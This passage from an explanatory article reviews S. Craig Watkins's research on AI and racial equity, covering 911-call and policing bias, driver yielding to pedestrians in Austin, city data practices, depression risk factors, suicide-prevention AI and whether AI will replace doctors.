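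He would also give people more rights over their data. He was developing a mental health tool, and told MIT News that its users must have "complete control" over how their data is shared and what a care provider sees. This could conflict with his advice to the hiring company. If many applicants refuse to state their race, the company may still be unable to measure bias, or may get a misleading result from those who do answer. He also wants the public to understand AI better, which would help people question these systems but would not give them the power to change them.

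### The MIT initiative

Watkins applied some of these ideas in MIT's Initiative on Combatting Systemic Racism, which the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society launched around the time of his visit. The initiative brings together researchers from across MIT to develop computational tools that could help change institutions and social norms. It has separate teams for areas including health care, policing and housing.

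Watkins had two teams, one studying how discrimination arises in policing and the other in housing. He told MIT News that housing discrimination contributes significantly to the racial wealth gap. The policing team was building models from data on race, police interventions and responses, and looking for differences between regions. He said models could inform policy, but people would still have to write it and argue for it.

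### Are the police biased, or the callers?

Watkins later co-wrote *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the policing team's subject, with Fotini Christia, one of his sponsors at MIT, and four others. They argue that most earlier studies looked at only one stage of policing. They instead model a sequence in which an incident happens, someone may report it by calling 911, the police may stop the person involved, and the police may then take further action such as using force or making an arrest. Bias can enter when the public calls or when the police respond.

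Nobody has a complete record of who actually committed a crime. Han and colleagues get round this by assuming that, among people in the same circumstances, race and offending are unrelated. If neither callers nor police are biased, then white people and Black or Hispanic people whom callers report in the same area should be equally likely to face police action. The test subtracts one rate from the other:

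Gap = chance of police action for reported white people − chance for reported Black or Hispanic people

A gap too large to be chance means there is bias somewhere. The gap is negative when reported Black or Hispanic people face action more often, and positive when reported white people do. The test cannot identify the source of the bias without further assumptions. At an airport, where almost everyone screened is innocent, a gap must come mainly from how officers treat innocent people. If an accurate AI system flagged only offenders, the gap would come mainly from how officers treat offenders. People call 911 about both innocent people and offenders, so callers could also be the source.

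The researchers matched calls to stops in New York and New Orleans, and an appendix to the preprint adds Seattle.

| City | Years | 911 calls | Stops | Stops that began with a call | Reported group that mostly faced more police action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2018–2020 | 19,509,773 | 34,009 | 62% | Black and Hispanic |
| New Orleans | 2014–2020 | 2,160,679 | 349,942 | 39% | White |
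| Seattle | 2015–2019 | 722,863 | 29,743 | 55% | Black and Hispanic |

Han and colleagues attribute the New York result to biased policing and suggest the same for Seattle. They attribute the New Orleans result to the public calling 911 too readily about Black and Hispanic people.

To see how this could happen, suppose, again with invented numbers, that New Orleans police act against 10% of the offenders whom callers report and 1% of the innocent people, regardless of race. Half of the white people reported are innocent, so police act against 5.5% of the white people reported. Callers are quicker to suspect Black people, so 80% of the Black people reported are innocent, and police act against only 2.8% of the Black people reported. The police appear to be biased against white people, when in fact the callers are biased against Black people.

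This explanation fits the New Orleans data, but the data do not prove it. Police bias against white people would produce the same gap. Han and colleagues reject that possibility as unlikely, which is reasonable but doesn't rule it out. MIT's summary of the research, *The Police or the Public?*, more cautiously says that the result is "potentially" due to biased reporting. Callers and police could also both be biased against Black people, with the callers' bias hiding that of the police.

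A more serious weakness is that the data include a person's race only if police stopped them. About 94% of New Orleans calls and 99.9% of New York calls did not lead to a stop. For those calls, the researchers estimated race from the stops that followed similar calls in the same area. This can hide bias in the decision to stop someone. Suppose callers report 100 Black people and 100 white people for the same thing, and police stop 20 of the Black people and 10 of the white people. Two-thirds of the stops are of Black people, so the researchers would estimate that two-thirds of the calls were about Black people too. The estimated stop rate would then be 15% for both groups, when the real rates were 20% and 10%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are imperfect and propose using recordings of the calls to find out the race of the people reported.

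The test also leaves out stops that did not begin with a 911 call, which were most of the stops in New Orleans. And it uses the police precinct or district as a proxy for people's circumstances, which can vary widely within one precinct. In the published version, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with much smaller areas of 600 to 3,000 residents and got broadly the same results. This reduces the concern about the choice of area but does not address the missing data on race.

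The paper supports Watkins's view that racial disadvantage can build up across linked stages and that data from one stage can mislead. Someone who looked only at how New Orleans police treated the people callers reported might conclude that white people needed protection. If the paper's explanation is right, retraining officers would not fix the problem, because it starts with the callers.

It also complicates his argument, because interpersonal and systemic racism are harder to separate than his talk suggested. A caller who suspects a Black neighbour for no good reason may be showing the interpersonal racism that Watkins thinks developers overemphasise, but many such calls, passed on to the police, can add up to a systemic pattern. The paper's example of AI policing also assumes a system that is usually right about who is an offender, whereas Watkins's example is a program that picked out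 an innocent man. Han and colleagues say they are not recommending systems like the one in their example.

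## What have his AI projects in Texas studied, and what did they find?

Watkins runs his AI research in Texas through the IC² Institute and Good Systems, the university's programme on ethical AI. Most of the published results are about the people and records that AI systems would learn from, rather than the systems themselves. His colleagues did some of the work without him.

### Good Systems

According to Microsoft's *Building Equity in AI*, UT Austin launched Good Systems in 2019 to bring researchers from different departments together on shared problems. The programme funds research teams, and in September 2023 it funded five projects in areas such as racial justice, surveillance and smart cities. Teams can also use outside money, and the US Department of Transportation helped pay for the pedestrian research described below.

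The project Watkins leads has had several names. An undated Microsoft interview that mentions the pandemic calls it "Designing AI for Racial Justice" and names him as lead principal investigator. Another early name, "AI and the Future of Racial Justice", still appears in the project's web address. In August 2025, when *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) reported on its pedestrian research, the project was called "Designing AI to Advance Racial Equity". It is now "Designing AI for Social Fairness". UT Austin's *Designing AI for Social Fairness* gives no reason for the change and no longer mentions race in its description of the project. Watkins had argued at MIT that fairness was too narrow a goal.

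Watkins also worked with the City of Austin's Equity Office on a toolkit that lets departments check for racial inequity in their budgets, staffing and use of AI.

### Whom do drivers stop for?

*Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, uses video recorded for 54 days between April and June 2024 at two Austin intersections, one on the university campus and the other on a busy frontage road. Watkins was not an author, but his Good Systems project helped pay for the study.

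Trained assistants reviewed the video frame by frame and recorded each pedestrian's apparent sex, age and skin tone, and signs that someone might be homeless, such as a shopping cart full of belongings. They logged 20,995 crossings, and 17,251 remained after the researchers removed incomplete records. The pedestrian met a vehicle in 2,767 of these crossings, and the driver failed to yield in 368 (13.3%) of those encounters.

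The researchers used logistic regression to separate the effects of different characteristics. This method gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and converts the total, s, into a probability:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

For example, a young white woman who crosses alone and legally in the afternoon, with no sign of homelessness, has a total of −2.384 in the model, which means an 8.4% chance that the driver will not yield. If she were Black or Brown, the total would rise by 0.244 and the chance would be 10.5%. If she were white but appeared homeless, the total would rise by 0.985 and the chance would be 19.8%.

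The table gives the observed rates, then the average difference after the model allows for the other characteristics.

| Pedestrian | Driver failed to yield | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12.5% | Baseline |
| Brown | 16.2% | 22% more likely |
| Black | 16.9% | 22% more likely |
| Woman | 12.0% | Baseline |
| Man | 14.0% | 22% more likely |
| Aged 40 or under | 11.5% | Baseline |
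| Over 40 | 23.2% | 85% more likely |
| No sign of homelessness | 12.7% | Baseline |
| Signs of homelessness | 39.7% | 113% more likely |
| Crossing legally | 12.4% | Baseline |
| Crossing illegally | 34.8% | 150% more likely |

Black pedestrians crossed illegally more often than white pedestrians, but the model accounts for this, so it does not explain the gap in how drivers treated them. But the results for skin tone and sex are the least certain in the table. Both are barely statistically significant, and the researchers tried many versions of the model before choosing this one. The result for homelessness is much larger, but it comes from only about 58 encounters.

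The cameras also could not show why a driver failed to stop. Haddad and colleagues suggest unconscious racial bias, which is plausible given earlier field experiments, but they did not test drivers' attitudes. They also suggest that drivers lose patience with older pedestrians who walk slowly. The rates could be different elsewhere, because both intersections had signals and drivers near a campus may be unusually alert to people on foot. Haddad and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper on pedestrian crashes that Watkins co-wrote, among studies in which racial or income gaps often remained after accounting for roads and exposure to traffic.

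Chandra Bhat, the civil engineer who led the research, told Wolman that a driverless car trained on this footage "would yield less to people with darker skin." This is a reasonable prediction for a car that learns by imitating human drivers. A car programmed to stop for anyone in a crosswalk would not copy those drivers' choices, though it could still fail to detect some people. According to a poster on the study by Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues, AI could reduce the bias, or biased training data could build it into detection systems.

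*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It introduces a benchmark for language and vision models that some researchers want to use to make driving decisions. The models tested showed statistically significant bias by skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age and socio-economic status, among other traits. Disability produced the most consistent bias. The benchmark tests models' decisions, not cars in traffic, but it shows that a model can be biased without exposure to the Austin footage.

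Bhat's team also built a virtual reality version of a Manhattan intersection to study pedestrians. People wearing a headset decide when to cross as the researchers change the traffic and the behaviour of virtual pedestrians. They then answer questions about their background and how safe they feel. As of August 2025, the team hoped to test about 100 people.

### What do city employees need?

Watkins co-wrote *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how city staff try to use data and technology fairly. The researchers interviewed 36 employees from ten departments of a large, unnamed American city between summer 2021 and winter 2022. The city's Equity Office recruited people for the first round of interviews and sat in on them. The researchers realised that this might have made staff guarded, so they held the second round without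 the office.

Departments wanted more detailed data because averages hid people who needed help. The watershed department, which deals with flooding, scored vulnerability by census tract, but its staff found households at high risk of displacement in tracts rated low-risk. The department had also relied on calls to 311, the city's complaints line, but staff realised that the callers were mostly people who spoke English, had time to phone and trusted the city. Like the 911 calls in the policing paper, the 311 records partly reflected who was willing to call.

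But detailed data can reveal people's identities. The transportation department published anonymised records of scooter and e-bike trips, then withdrew them when a researcher showed that he could identify individual riders.

The most important finding for Watkins's argument about race-aware models is that housing staff wanted to consider race when distributing money to prevent displacement, but the city's lawyers advised them to use low income instead. Other departments used gaps in tree cover or a federal index of social vulnerability. Developers of race-unaware models worry that such proxies will bring race back into decisions, which is what these employees wanted. The employees also knew that proxies had limits, and one in housing said that with them "there are some people who experienced harm who are never repaired". A city that wanted a race-aware model could face the same legal obstacle,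 even if the model worked well.

Staff mostly wanted modest technology. One suggested that residents could measure a room with a phone, which would save them the cost of an inspector's visit. Another wanted software to sort survey responses and show which communities the city had not heard from. All the employees opposed replacing human decision-making. Some distrusted vendors, one of whom had pitched an AI product for use with homeless people. An employee said most cities could not assess what companies were selling them.

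The study covers one city. Its interviews ended by about the time ChatGPT appeared, so employees' views on AI may have changed since. The problems with missing data and legal limits are less likely to have gone away.

### Depression and social conditions

Watkins's health research includes a statistical study of depression, which UT Austin's *Designing AI to Advance Racial Equity* lists among the project's publications. The study did not use or test an AI model. *The role of social determinants of health in mental health* (Kammer-Kerwick, Cox and colleagues, 2024) analysed data on 86,954 American adults from All of Us, a federal research programme that combines surveys with medical records. Of these adults, 14.1% had a recorded diagnosis of major depression.

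The researchers again used logistic regression, in three stages. They began with characteristics such as age, income, race and sex, then added ten social conditions, including loneliness, food insecurity and discrimination. In the last stage they tested whether four of those conditions had different effects on different groups.

Loneliness had by far the strongest link with depression. In the second stage, the odds of a diagnosis were 6.89 times as high for someone at the top of the loneliness scale as for someone at the bottom. The difference in probability is smaller: if the chance at the bottom of the scale was 10%, the chance at the top would be about 43%. Food insecurity raised the odds by 30% and discrimination by 40%. Neighbourhood cohesion made no clear difference.

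In the third stage the figure for loneliness rose to 14.0, but this applies only to the comparison group, white heterosexual men. It was about 6 for white heterosexual women and about 3 for white people in sexual and gender minorities. Loneliness was linked to depression in all three groups, most strongly in white heterosexual men.

The racial results are harder to interpret. In the second stage, Black participants had 23% lower odds of a diagnosis than white participants in otherwise similar circumstances, and Asian participants had 58% lower odds. Kammer-Kerwick and colleagues warn that people with less access to mental health care are less likely to be diagnosed. Their data support this, since insured participants had 58% higher odds of a diagnosis, and insurance is more likely to help people get diagnosed than to make them depressed. A model trained on these records could therefore underestimate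 depression in people who rarely see a doctor, much as a model trained on arrest records can overestimate crime in heavily policed areas.

The difference between Black and white participants lost statistical significance in the third stage. Kammer-Kerwick and colleagues attribute this largely to social conditions affecting the groups differently, but the evidence for that is weak. The third-stage figure compares Black and white participants who score zero on all four conditions, so it no longer measures the average difference between the groups. None of the tests for whether the conditions' effects differed by race met the paper's own threshold for significance.

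The sample was also about 80% white, and 39% of participants were 65 or older. The study cannot establish whether loneliness caused depression or resulted from it, since either can lead to the other.

### Suicide among Black youth

In March 2024, UT Austin announced that a team from the university and Cornell had won a National Institutes of Health grant to develop AI-based interventions to prevent suicide among Black youth. Suicide was then the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 24, and rates were higher for Black children than for other children. Ying Ding of UT Austin's School of Information leads the $1 million project, and Watkins works on it with her.

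The project aims to develop and validate AI methods that identify social risks for individual young people, and to find ways to build trust in AI in underserved communities. According to UT Austin's *Use AI ML to Address the Crisis of Black Youth Suicide*, the team planned to work with two historically Black universities, Prairie View A&M and Tuskegee, to learn what makes people distrust these tools. The team also proposed an advisory board.

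Watkins described the work in slides for Texas Suicide Prevention's *AI Suicide Prevention and the Underserved* (2024). The slides cover "digital phenotyping", which here means collecting social, behavioural and environmental data about a person in real time to inform their care. In October 2024, he was still recruiting partners for a pilot. Families need to trust a tool that follows a teenager's behaviour this closely, because it will be useless if they refuse it and could do harm if the data reach the wrong people.

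Silicon Hills News, an Austin technology publication, reported that his team had also built a chatbot for parents with postpartum depression and was designing another for mental health more generally.

### The IC² Institute turns to health

UT Austin News announced that the IC² Institute would prioritize AI and health in 2024, two years after Watkins became its director. The institute now focuses on human-complementary AI, which is designed to extend what skilled people do instead of replacing them.

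One of the IC² Institute's main projects is about safety-net providers, the clinics and practitioners who serve uninsured, underinsured and other underserved patients. The Episcopal Health Foundation commissioned a strategy paper on how these providers might use AI. For this work, the institute surveyed 230 doctors, nurses and other practitioners in urban and rural Texas about AI and what would make them and their patients trust it. According to the institute's 2024–25 annual report, *The Pursuit of Human Agency in the Era of AI*, the answers suggested that practitioners were uncertain about fitting AI into their work.

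That uncertainty is understandable. According to an IC² Institute article (2025), it is unclear whether community health centres can afford the technology, whether rural areas have the infrastructure for it, and whether it can adapt to patients' languages and cultures. A model trained on insured patients may also be less reliable for uninsured ones, according to the article. The survey is useful for finding such problems, but its 230 respondents cannot represent every safety-net provider in Texas, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

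The institute also paid for four projects with the university's Dell Medical School. One team is building an epilepsy questionnaire that adapts its questions to a family's answers, as a specialist would. The other projects concern skin cancer screening, the detection of colorectal polyps, and heart and brain health in children. Each team had to report monthly on faults it found in the design or use of its AI and how to reduce them. These projects come closer to testing Watkins's ideas than the survey does, because the teams can check whether a change makes a model work better for the patients it previously worked poorly for.

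### Will AI replace doctors?

In 2025 the institute interviewed doctors from leading medical schools and practices who were early users of AI. It asked how they used AI, how AI affected their relationships with patients, and which tasks they thought should be left to humans. The first academic paper from these interviews was forthcoming, according to the annual report.

Watkins has since concluded more broadly from them that AI will not lead to a jobless future. In October 2025 he said that many human skills are "difficult to assign to an algorithm". *New Skills and Workflows Redefine Human Agency in the Era of AI* (Watkins, 2026) accepts that "AI will eliminate many jobs" but argues that it will also create jobs and change others. Although some of the doctors could imagine AI doing many of their traditional tasks, Watkins concluded that it would change how doctors take notes, diagnose and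 choose treatments, not replace them. He pointed to new skills they were developing, such as managing software that listens to consultations and judging when to use AI.

Other evidence from 2026 makes this less certain. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reported that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. This contradicts the long-held expectation in medical computing that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone. Users may be rejecting the AI's good answers or failing to get them out of it, which is the opposite of the automation bias that worried Watkins in policing. Many participants had never used advanced generative AI, however, so training might close the gap.

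Another study compared doctors with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The study used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department, according to *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026). Two doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing whether a person or the model had made them. The model matched or beat the doctors at every stage, and its lead was largest when patients had just arrived and the least information was available.

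Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that this did not mean AI could replace doctors. The model worked from written information that people had gathered, whereas a doctor also examines patients, notices hesitation in their voices and calls other people to find out more. This supports Watkins's view that doctors will still have work to do, but it is a weaker defence of their judgement, because the model did better at the reasoning itself. Hospitals might keep doctors for examinations and conversation but rely on AI for more of the diagnosis, and so might need fewer doctors.

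The interviews cannot settle this. They are a good way to learn how doctors use AI and which new tasks it gives them. But early adopters at leading institutions probably have more interest in the technology, and more support, than doctors in rural clinics. The early adopters also have a stake in believing that their judgement still matters. A doctor may sincerely feel that AI has deepened her thinking even if her diagnoses are no better than before, or are worse than the AI's own.

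Watkins plans experiments and simulations with Dell Medical School, Good Systems and the university's design department. To test his claim, the experiments would need to compare how doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors trained to use AI handle the same cases. If the trained doctors did best, that would be much stronger evidence for the new skills he describes.
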